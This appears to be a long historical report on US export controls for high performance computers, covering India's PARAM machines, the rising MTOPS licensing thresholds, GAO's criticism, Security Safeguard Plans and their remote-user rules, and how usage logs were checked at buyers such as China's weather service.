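Milhollin thought the outcome vindicated the policy. He said India's ability to build a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle. On this view, the policy had succeeded if it left India with a worse computer or made it spend time and talent on getting one.

The simplest version of Cray's argument cannot be right, because the dates don't fit. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* says that C-DAC delivered its first model, the PARAM 8000, in July 1991, well over a year before the Bangalore sale collapsed. The earlier negotiations are a more plausible cause of India's programme. EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, dates C-DAC's creation to November 1987 and attributes it to India's trouble buying supercomputers abroad. But India had signed the agreement for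 the XMP-14 only a month before. If the difficulty of buying from America started the programme, selling India a smaller machine under strict conditions was not enough to stop it.

Ahluwalia argued the reverse, that India's decision to build its own computer had helped persuade the Americans to sell. This fits the dates less well because Reagan approved the safeguards in March 1987, before C-DAC existed, though Washington may already have known of India's plans.

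C-DAC's first goal was to build a computer with a peak speed of one gigaflops, or a billion arithmetic operations per second, within three years and for 300 million rupees. India Environment Portal's *High tech competition* puts the final cost at 370 million rupees and 300 person-years of work, at a time when an advanced Cray cost as much as 300 million rupees. The processors came from abroad, and a profile by C-DAC lists chips from the British company Inmos and the American companies Intel and Sun. India could assemble a rival to the Cray from parts that were much easier to buy than a complete machine, whose sale the United States could hold up.

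It is unclear how well the PARAM could compete with Cray's machines. Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had agreed to buy, though far less powerful than Cray's best. The figure probably compares theoretical peaks. Halan gives the PARAM 8600 a reported peak of 6 gigaflops, and one twenty-eighth of that is about 214 million operations per second, close to the peak of a single X-MP processor. A parallel computer reaches its peak only when programmers can divide a problem so that every processor stays busy.

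Indian engineers adapted the forecasting centre's weather program from the Cray to PARAM, which allowed a more practical comparison. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the adaptation at C-DAC and later joined Cray's parent company, said that PARAM "did not give exact results" and performed unstably. Vijay Bhatkar, C-DAC's director, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had met the benchmarks anyway. Both men had a product to sell. But when C-DAC competed to replace the weather computer in 1997, even the seller's side put its newer PARAM 9000 at only twice the old Cray's performance, far short of a 28-to-1 advantage.

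PARAM did not become much of a competitor abroad either. Martin and Raghuram report that C-DAC had sold 30 machines by October 1996, four of them outside India. In 1998 Ahmed and Mazumdar found that three American manufacturers dominated the Indian market for powerful computers.

In its assessment that year, GAO also judged that India, like China and Russia, built computers in small numbers and of lower quality and power than those of the leading producers. Energy Department officials believed that PARAM ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, although they could not get access to test it. American companies told GAO that they had lost no sales to foreign suppliers in Tier 3, the group of countries, including India, that US rules from 1996 treated as a security or proliferation risk. This evidence weakens the broader claim that the policy had created a serious commercial rival, though it is consistent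 with Cray's complaint about Bangalore, where the company lost the order because of delay.

The security half of Cray's argument is stronger. The Energy Department concluded in 1998 that India could make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS in its nuclear weapons programme, because its tests that May had given it new data. PARAM's estimated speed was within that range. A theoretical rating does not establish that PARAM could run weapons codes well, but a commercially disappointing computer can still be useful to a weapons laboratory. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear research establishment, had also built its own parallel computer because it could not use a Cray. In 1996 the head of its computer division said that it still wanted a Cray for "high-speed jobs", which supports Milhollin's view that the home-made machines were inferior.

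Any advantage the United States gained at Bangalore was short-lived. In The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998), Milhollin reported that the Commerce Department had licensed an IBM supercomputer for the same institute. IBM installed the machine in 1994, and it ran at 1.4 billion operations per second, nominally faster than No. 1205. IBM raised this to 5.8 billion in 1997 without a licence, relying on an exception for civilian buyers, and the US Customs Service opened an investigation. IBM said it had no indication of any use beyond university research.

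## The performance threshold for computer exports, 1993–2006

The exception IBM relied on in Bangalore came from January 1996 rules that let civilian buyers in India receive computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. A computer that needed no licence usually came with no safeguards either, so the performance threshold largely determined which foreign computers anyone had to supervise. The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 MTOPS for Tier 3 countries in 2002.

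### How the threshold rose

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled nearly every computer sold to communist countries. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first personal computers, including IBM's PC-XT, because manufacturers around the world were making them by the million and nobody could keep track of them. Officials then needed a line between mass-market machines and those still worth controlling. *Building on the Basics*, the 1995 Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues, reports that the first published proposal, in 1988, put the line at the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s.

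By 1993 the threshold was 195 MTOPS, and workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers use, were exceeding it. When President Clinton visited the workstation company Silicon Graphics that February, an employee challenged him to raise it. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS in September but settled for 1,500 in February 1994. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute the lower figure to Japan, which objected to the United States acting alone. Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998) attributes it to lobbying by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

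Computer companies still wanted looser controls. The Council on Competitiveness, an industry-friendly group, estimated that American firms lost $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the remaining controls. In October 1995 Clinton announced a much larger relaxation, which took effect in January 1996. It sorted countries into four tiers according to their weapons programmes, their own export controls, their relations with the United States and similar criteria.

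The 28 countries in Tier 1, mostly in Western Europe but including Japan, could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 2 had 106 countries, among them South Korea, South Africa and most of Latin America, and their buyers needed a licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries and two thresholds. Military buyers and those linked to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons needed a licence from 2,000 MTOPS, and everyone else needed one above 7,000. Above 10,000 MTOPS, the government could also require safeguards at the buyer's site. The seven countries in Tier 4, including Iran and North Korea, faced a virtual embargo.

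The limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 then rose five times in two and a half years. The government announced 12,300 MTOPS in July 1999, 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. From 2000 the rules no longer set a separate level for military buyers. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the 2002 increase followed the launch of the Itanium processor. One Itanium was rated at 6,500 MTOPS and a popular 32-processor Itanium server at 190,000, so the new limit was just high enough for companies to sell that server to Tier 3 countries without a licence.

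The table compares three of the earlier thresholds with machines or chips that were on general sale a few years later. The ratings come from GAO and from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Threshold | What it meant | Later mass-market product |
|---|---|---|
| 195 MTOPS (1992–1994) | Definition of a supercomputer | Personal computer with a 350 MHz Pentium II, 1998: 408 MTOPS |
| 2,000 MTOPS (from 1996) | Licence for military buyers in Tier 3 | One Itanium processor, 2002: 6,500 MTOPS |
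| 7,000 MTOPS (from 1996) | Licence for all buyers in Tier 3 | New desktop computer, 2004: 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS |

### When is a computer uncontrollable?

The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned the Stanford study to help them choose the 1996 levels. Goodman and colleagues looked for a workable range for the threshold. The bottom of the range was the speed of the most powerful computer that governments and vendors could no longer keep from a determined buyer. The top depended on which military work needed faster computers. A threshold below the range would be unenforceable, and one above it would release computers that mattered for this work and that the government could still control.

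To find the bottom, they considered six features of a computer:

- **Size.** A small machine is easy to move and needs no special cooling or power supply.
- **Age.** Owners replace computers quickly, and the maker may not know where the old ones go. One vendor said customers removed half its high-end systems within four years.
- **Scalability.** If the owner can add processors without the maker's help, the maker may not know how powerful the machine has become.
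- **Number in use.** A company can track a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Companies put the point at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand.
- **Dealers.** When a maker sells through resellers, no single company follows the machine from factory to user.
- **Entry price.** A basic model costing less than about half a million dollars is within the budget of many university and company departments, so it sells widely.

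Goodman and colleagues judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in mid-1995. They expected the uncontrollable level to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. For these forecasts, they assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after its first shipment, when many are in use and a second-hand market has developed. They acknowledged that one year might be more realistic for some models.

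For the top of the range, they reviewed about 700 Defense Department computing projects and interviewed the people behind some of them. One group of military uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included developing underwater sound sensors. Another began at about 10,000 MTOPS and included military weather forecasting and, for countries with test data, simulating nuclear blasts. But a great many projects needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. They wrote that the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon was "no longer controllable".

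The 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers fits this analysis well, because it was above the study's estimate of what could not be controlled and just below the first group of military uses. The 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers does not fit, because if the study was right, these buyers could get twice that power without anyone's permission. GAO found that officials could neither explain nor document how they had chosen the figure.

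### GAO's criticism and the Commerce Department's reply

In September 1998 GAO told a Senate subcommittee that the study had two serious weaknesses. The hearing record, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), shows that GAO was judging how the government had reached its decision and was not proposing its own threshold.

GAO's first complaint was that the study had no empirical basis for calling these computers uncontrollable. The study asserted that the cost of stopping leaks had become intolerable but never estimated it. Its cut-offs for the six features were vague, such as the range from 200 machines to several thousand.

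The study's own evidence on its main examples supports GAO here. The most powerful "uncontrollable" computers of 1995 were the Cray CS6400 and Silicon Graphics' Challenge series. The study reported that both companies were confident they knew where nearly all of these machines were, but could not know how many processors the owners had added. So in 1995 the case for no longer trying to control these models depended more on upgrading than on losing track of them.

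The second complaint was that the study had not examined what countries of concern could do with the computers, although its terms of reference required this. The study discussed only American military uses. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not collect enough information on other countries, and the study had recommended collecting more. But the government went ahead without a threat assessment. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories already had information on how such countries could use the machines for nuclear weapons, and the Commerce Department acknowledged that nobody had used it in making the decision. The Energy Department finished a formal study in June 1998, two and a half years after the new rules took effect. It concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme most, especially under a test ban.

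The Commerce Department replied that the President had wanted to replace "a relic of the Cold War". It argued that computers were changing fast, were widely available and hard to control, and mattered less to weapons programmes than GAO supposed. It also said that many military calculations ran well enough on ordinary machines, and that a fast computer alone would not improve a country's arms industry. When GAO asked for the research behind this last claim, the department cited only the Stanford study. GAO noted that the Defense Department's own list of critical military technologies described high performance computing as important to modern warfare and to developing weapons of mass destruction.

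They also disagreed about foreign availability. Under American law, a product is available abroad if buyers can get it from outside the United States without restriction, in enough quantity and of comparable enough quality to make the control ineffective. GAO found that, by this test, Tier 3 countries could not readily obtain computers above 2,000 MTOPS. The main foreign competitors were three Japanese companies, and Japan had similar controls. A German company had made a few sales to Tier 3 countries, also under national controls. China had built machines of about 2,500 MTOPS, and an Energy Department official said Russia had never built one faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

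The Commerce Department called foreign availability an outdated idea and preferred to consider worldwide availability, which included American computers that had passed through several owners. GAO pointed out that the department had told Congress that March that effective controls required "setting control levels above foreign availability".

Both sides could be right about the facts, since a Chinese laboratory might be unable to buy a fast computer from Japan but still find a used American one in a third country. German officials told GAO that they did not enforce American rules on the resale of American computers that had arrived without a licence, and GAO could not establish whether improper resales had occurred. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. But the Commerce Department needed evidence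 that such resales were common, and it gave GAO none.

### Upgrading and clustering

A buyer could also get past the threshold by starting with a computer below it and adding processors. The machines that worried Goodman and colleagues had several processors sharing one memory. To upgrade one, the owner switched it off, inserted more processor boards and restarted it, though the Cray CS6400 could be left on. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold one model with two processors for $128,000 and with 18 for $1.2 million. An exporter could ship the small version without a licence, and the buyer could later expand it into the large one.

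GAO asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer, and they could not provide any. This is only weak evidence that no such upgrades happened, because an owner could upgrade a computer without the vendor's knowledge.

In 1998 the Department of Commerce released a second study by Goodman and his co-authors, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, as part of the periodic reviews Clinton had ordered in 1993. The study discussed a proposal to rate each computer at the highest performance it could reach, rather than at its performance on the day of export. The two-processor machine would then count as an 18-processor one, so upgrading it in secret would not get around the threshold. GAO said this change would make such computers controllable again. GAO recommended that the government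 evaluate the idea, along with physically modifying computers for Tier 3 countries so that owners could not expand them. The Defense Department said it would consider further options, and the Commerce Department did not comment on the recommendation.

The drawback is that many cheap machines would need licences because of what they might become. The proposal would also do nothing about clustering, in which the owner links separate computers by a network and divides a problem among them. Five of the 1998 personal computers in the table have a combined theoretical performance of more than 2,000 MTOPS, yet each is far below the limit. The software for clustering was free on the internet, so a cluster might contain no part that an export officer could usefully control.

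Like India's PARAM, a cluster seldom reached its theoretical peak. The networks that joined workstations were ten to a hundred times worse at passing data than the connections inside an integrated machine. Clusters did well when the computers could work independently, such as when each analysed a different image, but badly at weather prediction, where every part of the calculation constantly needs data from neighbouring parts. In most of the tests that Goodman and colleagues cited, adding computers beyond about 8 or 12 brought little further improvement. Because of these limits, they did not use clusters to set the lower limit of their range.

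A sale to a Russian weapons laboratory raised the same possibility. In early 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had bought several Silicon Graphics computers, which the company had exported without a licence. Press reports put their capability at about 4,500 MTOPS. Johnston writes that, according to GAO, the laboratory could cluster them to reach 9,000 or even 14,000 MTOPS, above the 7,000 MTOPS limit for unlicensed sales to civilian buyers.

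The MTOPS formula could not rate a network of computers. By early 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had all called for abandoning the measure. Clinton said in his last month in office that he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but a 1997 law required him to keep them.

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement approved a replacement called adjusted peak performance, and the United States adopted it in 2006. The new metric measures how fast a computer can add and multiply long decimal numbers, in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). McLoughlin and Fergusson report critics' objection that switching to teraflops merely replaced one measure of speed with another.

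### Fewer licences

The 1996 rules reduced the number of exports that the government reviewed in advance. In fiscal year 1995 the Commerce Department received 459 licence applications for high performance computers, approved 395 and denied one. In fiscal 1997 it received 125, approved 42 and denied six. Exporters withdrew the rest. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain the whole decline.

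American companies' exports of high performance computers rose from 301 in fiscal 1995 to 3,330 in fiscal 1997, even though the later figure leaves out machines between 1,500 and 2,000 MTOPS. Almost 96% of exports in the first two years of the new system needed no licence. These included all 77 computers that went to China between January 1996 and September 1997, and all 19 that went to India.

The old system had rarely stopped a sale outright, and officials issued only one denial in 1995. It was more useful for letting officials check the buyer and impose conditions, and perhaps for discouraging some companies from applying. After 1996 the exporter had to decide whether a Tier 3 buyer was civilian, often without the intelligence that the government had. Silicon Graphics said it had not known that its Russian customer was a weapons laboratory, although the laboratory stated on its own website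 that it designed nuclear explosives.

Congress partly reversed the change in November 1997. Companies now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and the sale needed a licence if any of four departments objected within ten days. The law also required inspections after delivery. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS level, the President had to justify the change to Congress and wait six months. That was a long wait for the computer industry. A Sun Microsystems executive had testified in 1994 that the company's products lasted 18 months on average.

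## The standard Security Safeguard Plan and its rules for remote users

When a computer for a Tier 3 country needed a licence, the buyer had to sign a Security Safeguard Plan. By 2004 most buyers were signing a standard text.

### From 36 possible safeguards to a standard form

The standard text is much shorter than the list of 36 safeguard conditions in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (January 1996). Officials could choose from these conditions after reviewing an application.

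Under some of these conditions, officials could require the American seller to station staff in the buyer's computer centre and do all the maintenance. Only the seller's staff would be able to change the operating system or the password system. Officials could also require an electronic connection through which the seller would audit the work remotely.

The 1996 list also described a way to check programs before they ran at full scale. Once staff had verified that an application fitted the licence, users would write and test the program in a "development mode". The centre's security staff and the seller's representatives had to certify the program before it could use the computer's full resources, and after that nobody could modify it without approval. The computer would also record how each certified job ran and build up a statistical profile, so unusual behaviour would have been easier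 to notice.

A university would have to set up a peer review group with experts from each department that used the computer. The group would review every request, set a normal level of use for each project and report monthly on runs that exceeded it. In 1985 NSF's director had expected colleagues to notice excessive use informally, but the 1996 list made monitoring for it a duty.

The standard plan left out most of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a web page for exporters, gives the plan's full text. The table compares the plan with the 1996 list of conditions, though a particular buyer might have faced only some of them.

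| Safeguard | 1996 list | Standard plan |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Security staff inspect them daily and keep them for a year | Security staff inspect them as necessary and keep them for two years |
| Programs | Security staff and the seller certify them before full-scale runs | Security staff inspect them as necessary |
| Seller's role | May station staff, maintain the computer and control the password system | Receives reports of breaches and may inspect |
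| Independent audit | Every quarter | None |
| Usage reports | Monthly | None |
| US inspection | On short notice, at least once a year | On short notice, with no set frequency |

Officials could still add conditions for a riskier user or a more powerful computer. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2004 *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* estimated that about 90% of licences for Tier 3 countries came with the standard plan.

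Officials seem to have expected light supervision even earlier. A notice in the Federal Register (1998), the government's official journal, estimated that the record-keeping rules would take 30 respondents a total of 92 hours a year, or about three hours each. The 1996 rule had allowed half an hour for each monthly usage report, or six hours a year, so officials cannot have assumed in 1998 that a typical user wrote one every month.

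### What the user promised

The user could run only those activities that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved. The plan also listed forbidden uses:

- national security work that the exporting country's government had not authorised
- nuclear explosives and parts specially designed for them
- rockets and unmanned aircraft capable of delivering weapons of mass destruction
- facilities for producing chemical or biological weapons
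- nuclear fuel facilities and heavy water plants in countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The rule about approved activities prohibited more than the listed uses. A weather centre that used its computer to design cars would have broken its promise, even though car design is harmless. This made the plan easier to apply, because an inspector who found unapproved work did not have to prove that it was for a weapon.

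The user also needed written permission from BIS to resell the computer or transfer it to someone else in the same country. BIS had to agree before the user added processors or combined the computer with others in a way that would raise its performance rating. For licensed computers, this rule dealt with the upgrading problem that had worried GAO.

### Who guarded the computer

The user had to keep the computer in a secure building and run software that admitted only authorised people, detected attempted break-ins, limited each person's use and produced logs. The software also had to protect the logs, the passwords and the operating system from tampering.

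"Security personnel" at the site were responsible for most of the remaining work. They had to arrange round-the-clock monitoring, decide whether each user's work conformed to the licence, and refuse a password to anyone whose work did not. They supervised the opening of accounts and the assignment of passwords, and had to change passwords often and at unpredictable times. They also had to inspect programs "as necessary" and remove any that broke the conditions.

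Under the 1996 list, the buyer supplied the people who approved users, inspected programs and looked after the logs, and nothing in the standard plan puts them under anyone else's authority. The plan was therefore much better at catching a dishonest user at an honest institution than a dishonest institution. A university that could lose its computer had good reason to stop a visiting researcher from running missile calculations. But if the university itself wanted to do missile work, its own employees would be doing the checking. The 1996 list had partly dealt with this by letting only the seller's staff change the operating and password systems.

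The seller had little to do under the standard plan. The user had to report any actual or suspected security breach to the seller's representatives immediately. Under the 1996 list, the seller then had to tell the Commerce Department about any possible violation of the safeguards, but the standard plan left out this step. Only the user signed the plan, so any duty on the seller to pass on the report had to come from the licence.

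The US government could inspect the site on short notice. Its inspectors could analyse any program that had run on the computer, compare current and archived logs with the approved uses, and check that every user was acceptable. The user had to keep at least two years of data on computer use and security incidents ready for BIS to review.

But the plan set no minimum period for keeping the programs themselves. An inspector might see in the logs that someone had run a very long job 18 months earlier, but find that the program no longer existed. The 1996 list had addressed this problem by having staff sample users' files, including their source code, and store the samples for inspectors.

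The only penalty in the standard text is loss of access for people who misused passwords. According to the 1996 list, a violation could lead the government to suspend the licence or withhold spare parts, which were one of the few things the buyer still needed from the United States once the computer was in another country.

### What counted as computational access

The plan's restrictions on remote use depend on its definition of computational access, which is "the ability to create, load, or execute a program". The definition includes system administration, but not retrieving stored data or entering and receiving "transactional data" through an approved program, such as one for banking.

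A bank clerk, for example, can enter an account number and an amount, and the bank's central computer then runs a fixed program to make the payment. The clerk doesn't have computational access because they can't make the computer calculate anything else, whereas a programmer at the same bank can and therefore does have it. A forecaster who only downloads finished weather maps doesn't have computational access either.

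This definition was sensible, because a supercomputer is of little use to a weapons designer who cannot choose what it calculates. But it does not cover results, so if an authorised user ran a forbidden simulation, someone elsewhere could download the output without having computational access. To prevent this, the site's security staff had to catch the forbidden program.

Engineering software is harder to classify. An engineer using an airflow package enters the shape and speed of an object, and the package calculates the forces on it. The engineer writes no code, but could enter the shape of a missile as easily as that of a lorry. This probably counts as executing a program, because a missile's shape is unlike a banking transaction, the plan's only example of transactional data. However, the plan does not define the term.

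The definition also mattered for nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, who needed US permission for any physical or computational access. The plan made an exception for certain commercial users, which only had to deny these nationals "user-accessible programmability", the ability to program the computer. In the 1996 rules, the businesses that could qualify for lighter terms included banks, insurers and companies running reservation systems or retail stock control. Under the plan, a Syrian clerk at an insurance company covered by the exception could process claims on the computer but could not write programs for it.

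The 1996 list also prohibited anyone from doing work on the computer on behalf of these nationals, a clause the standard plan does not have. A similar ban on access once applied to computers that companies exported under the licence exception, without an individual licence. The government had removed that ban by 2012, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) marks the paragraph as "Reserved". The exception still barred the release of controlled technology and source code to nationals of all six countries except Libya, which was no longer on the list.

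### Permission for remote users

Nobody could have remote computational access unless BIS authorised it. If it did, the user had to take "appropriate steps" to protect the system and keep audit trails of all users. An audit trail is a record that links each action on the computer to an account.

The 1996 list had been far more specific about remote terminals than the standard plan, which relied mainly on records. The list required each terminal to be as physically secure as the computer centre and to have only a small share of the computer's resources. Terminals had to connect over a dedicated line, and staff had to check each person's identity before letting them in. A separate machine had to examine outside data before it reached the main computer. The list thus combined the terminal protection that NSF had rejected in 1985 with the front-end checks that NSF had proposed instead, neither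 of which the standard plan specified.

Records at the computer centre cannot show who is at a keyboard in another city, so BIS wanted someone at the remote site to accept responsibility, at least where remote users could do a lot with the computer. According to the 2004 guidance, the exporter had to state in the application whether there would be remote users, where they would be, and whether they would have full or limited computational access.

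If remote users had full access and could run programs of their choice, BIS might require an addendum to the plan for each remote site. Usually someone at the site, or someone responsible for it, had to sign it. But if the remote users belonged to a large corporation and could run only certain applications, such as business or financial software, one plan was enough for the whole company. An official at the parent company or the system administrator signed that plan.

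The difference is reasonable. A university in one city has little authority over researchers employed by an institute in another, and may not know them, so it helps to have a local person who can answer for them. A corporation already has authority over its branch staff, who have less room for misuse because they can use only particular applications.

### When a foreign government had to certify the plan

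In 1996 the rules required the importing country's export control authorities to certify every safeguard plan. By 2004 BIS usually accepted the user's signature alone, but it would "most likely" require government certification if the user was a university or military body in a Tier 3 country, or if the computer was especially powerful.

The user signed the plan and took it to the appropriate agency of its own government. The agency certified it and handed it to an official at the US embassy, usually a commercial or economic officer, who forwarded it to the licensing officer at BIS. The exporter could identify the right agency, explain the procedure and contact the embassy, but was not allowed to handle the plan. This presumably gave BIS more confidence that the foreign government had seen and approved it.

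The 1996 certificate committed the foreign government to little. The government's agency certified that the buyer "has declared" that it would use the computer for the stated purposes and follow the safeguards. It also promised to tell the United States about any evidence that might undermine the safeguards, such as a change of ownership. It did not promise to inspect the computer or look for such evidence, although American officials could ask for further assurances in particular cases.

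The certificate put the foreign government on record and gave American officials an agency to approach if they suspected a violation, but it offered little protection if that government wanted the weapons work done. The Department of Commerce's updated guidance in 2009 described only certification by the user.

Every licensed export of a high performance computer to China also needed an end-user certificate from the Chinese trade ministry. The ministry did not issue certificates for companies that were not legal entities under Chinese law, so exporters selling to those companies submitted an American form instead.

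### The procedure for a university and a company

In an example from the 2004 guidance, a user has a computer rated at 69,000 MTOPS and wants to add 140,000 MTOPS. The exporter must enter 209,000 on the application and describe both the old and new equipment, because officials will evaluate the final system. The combined machine is above the Tier 3 limit of 190,000 MTOPS, although each part is below it.

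BIS added that a system's rating "is not always an arithmetic summation" of its components' ratings, and referred exporters to a technical note in the regulations. Exporters therefore had to apply the official formula to the whole system, which might give a different total than simple addition would. The 2009 guidance restated the example in the newer measure, weighted teraflops, adding 0.50 to 0.70 to get 1.2.

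Suppose the owner in the 2004 example is a university in a Tier 3 country, and researchers at two other institutes will log in and run their own programs. The exporter reports the total rating, the location of both institutes and that their researchers will have full computational access. BIS examines the application more closely than most, as it does for universities, research institutions and military users.

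The university signs the standard plan and most likely has to obtain its government's certification through the US embassy. Each institute may also have to provide an addendum signed by someone responsible for that site. BIS could therefore receive commitments from three institutions and a certificate from a government. After delivery, the university's security staff must approve every researcher, including those at the institutes, inspect programs where necessary, and keep two years of records.

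Now suppose the owner is an insurance company whose branch staff use the computer only to process claims. One signature from the parent company or the system administrator covers all the branches. Government certification is unlikely unless BIS considers 209,000 MTOPS particularly high. Clerks who only enter claims and read the replies have no computational access under the plan. The company's programmers and administrators do have it, and the security staff must approve them and check their work, as at the university.

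Either exporter could save time by getting the plan signed before BIS finished its review. But if the reviewing agencies then wanted more safeguards, the exporter had to go back to the user for an addendum.

### Remote access to a Saudi supercomputer

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, a Tier 3 country, applies similar conditions to users of its supercomputer Shaheen III, which is subject to US export controls. KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) refer to US export licences and do not mention a safeguard plan, but their list of prohibited activities follows the standard plan closely, in places almost word for word. The list goes further than the plan by banning all military work and the development of conventional weapons.

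Shaheen III users may work only in approved fields, which include desalination, crops, climate and computational fluid dynamics (the simulation of flowing air and liquids). An approved field can still include forbidden work, but KAUST also requires a detailed proposal for each project and a report at least every three months on everything the project has done on the computer.

An outside organisation must sign a letter before its researchers can apply. In the text KAUST (2024) provides, the organisation agrees not to use the computer for intelligence work, weapons, rockets, drones or satellites, and names the senior researchers who may approve accounts for its staff. As with the addendum for remote sites, someone at each organisation takes responsibility for its users, but the letter goes to KAUST, not the US government. Each user must then apply individually, and KAUST checks both users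 and organisations against the US government's list of restricted parties.

In March 2024, KAUST issued a fuller set of terms, first drafted in 2009 (KAUST, 2024). Users must agree to have their activity monitored and recorded, must not let anyone else use their accounts, and must report possible security breaches immediately. KAUST disables accounts that have been idle for 60 days, which makes it harder for someone to take over an account its owner has forgotten.

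KAUST's October 2024 procedures are weaker on inspecting programs. Administrators check requested software for copyright restrictions, but the procedures do not mention checking whether a program serves a forbidden purpose. If administrators reject a request, users may install the software themselves as long as this breaks no other rule. Any closer inspection would have to be required by the export licences. The written procedures rely mainly on knowing who the users are and what they have said they will do.

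### The legal basis before and after 2006

After the January 1996 rules, the Commerce Department reorganised the Export Administration Regulations. It put the requirements for high performance computers in their own section, § 742.12, and the safeguard conditions in a separate supplement to Part 742.

The department deleted both § 742.12 and the supplement on 24 April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that § 742.12 repeated licence requirements found elsewhere, and that the supplement was unnecessary because exporters could find a sample plan on the bureau's website. The bureau moved the requirement for a signed plan to paragraph (c)(2) of Supplement No. 2 to Part 748, the part on licence applications.

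The regulations used to list detailed safeguards, so exporters could see which conditions the government might impose. They still require a plan, but since 2006 they have not stated what it must contain. This makes it easier for officials to change the terms without issuing a new rule.

Some of the bureau's guidance did not match its rules. Under the 2006 rule, an exporter "must include" the signed plan with the application. In its 2009 guidance, the bureau only encouraged exporters to include the plan and told them it was not a requirement. The sample plan on the website also still referred to the deleted supplement to describe which commercial users qualified for an exception.

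The requirement was still in force in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, current to 17 May, requires a signed plan for exports of high performance computers to Tier 3 countries and to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries and parts to upgrade computers already there. The bureau's *Unique Application and Submission Requirements* has the same text as of 26 August, and still directs exporters to the web address that officials gave in 2006. Libya and Sudan no longer appear by name, but KAUST's copy of the country list places both in Tier 3, so the requirement still applies to them.

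In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security used the same supplement for new conditions on remote users. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a company that wants case-by-case review of certain AI chip exports to China to list the remote users who are in China, Russia or several other countries, or whose parent companies have headquarters there.

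## Reading the usage logs at China's weather service

The standard plan required buyers to keep usage logs but left reading them mostly to the buyers' own staff. At the China Meteorological Administration (CMA), the national weather service, an American named Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM specialist in weather computing, read them. He described the job to The Next Platform, a website that covers high-end computing, around 2015, after he had left China.

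IBM had sent Christidis there to manage its supercomputing work on climate and the environment, and he spent much of his time tuning CMA's computers to run weather programs well. IBM sold CMA a succession of machines. TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists one from 2000, and the last large one arrived in two halves in 2013 and 2014. IBM needed an export licence for a computer of that size, and the US government insisted that an American citizen check the logs. Christidis was already there, so he became "sort of like a supercomputer policeman". It is unclear whether he had also checked the logs of the earlier machines.

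### From log entry to quarterly report

Whenever someone ran a program, the computer logged the name of the executable (the program file that the machine runs) and the length of the run. The Next Platform also lists the number of "codes" the job used, which may be a mishearing of "cores", the processors it occupied. The logs must have identified users too, because Christidis compiled them by user as well as by application.

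Every three months he worked out statistics from all the logs, sorted the applications into groups and wrote a report. He sent it to IBM's offices in Washington, which submitted it to the government. The reports were meant to confirm that CMA used the computer only for weather forecasting. People from the US embassy sometimes came to ask him what the machines were doing, and visitors from the Defense Department occasionally did too. He told them that nothing had ever looked "remotely suspicious".

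By 1998 officials had given up reading the logs themselves, so they received only one man's conclusions. If he had put a disguised program in the wrong group, nobody could have found the mistake from his report.

IBM probably had employees watching other Chinese buyers besides CMA. According to the South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer start-up plays the patriot card*, IBM had to station three people at a Chinese customer's site to make sure the owner did not run nuclear simulations outside working hours. The article is about a Chinese competitor that hoped to gain from such conditions, but its account of IBM's monitoring fits what Christidis remembered.

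The Hong Kong Observatory, which bought a Cray for forecasting, had to accept much tighter control of the computer room. Tech Monitor reported that cameras watched the computer 24 hours a day and that only a handful of officers with security clearance could use it, not including Chan Chik-cheung, a senior forecaster. CMA could hardly have limited use to so few people, since it had 578 accounts on its IBM machines.

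### What a clean record is worth

Christidis knew that file names prove little, and joked that nobody was going to name a file "NUCLEAR_EXPLOSION.exe". A user can easily give a weapons program the name of a weather model, so the reviewer has to check whether the name fits the rest of the log entry, which shows who ran the job, for how long, how often and on how much of the machine.

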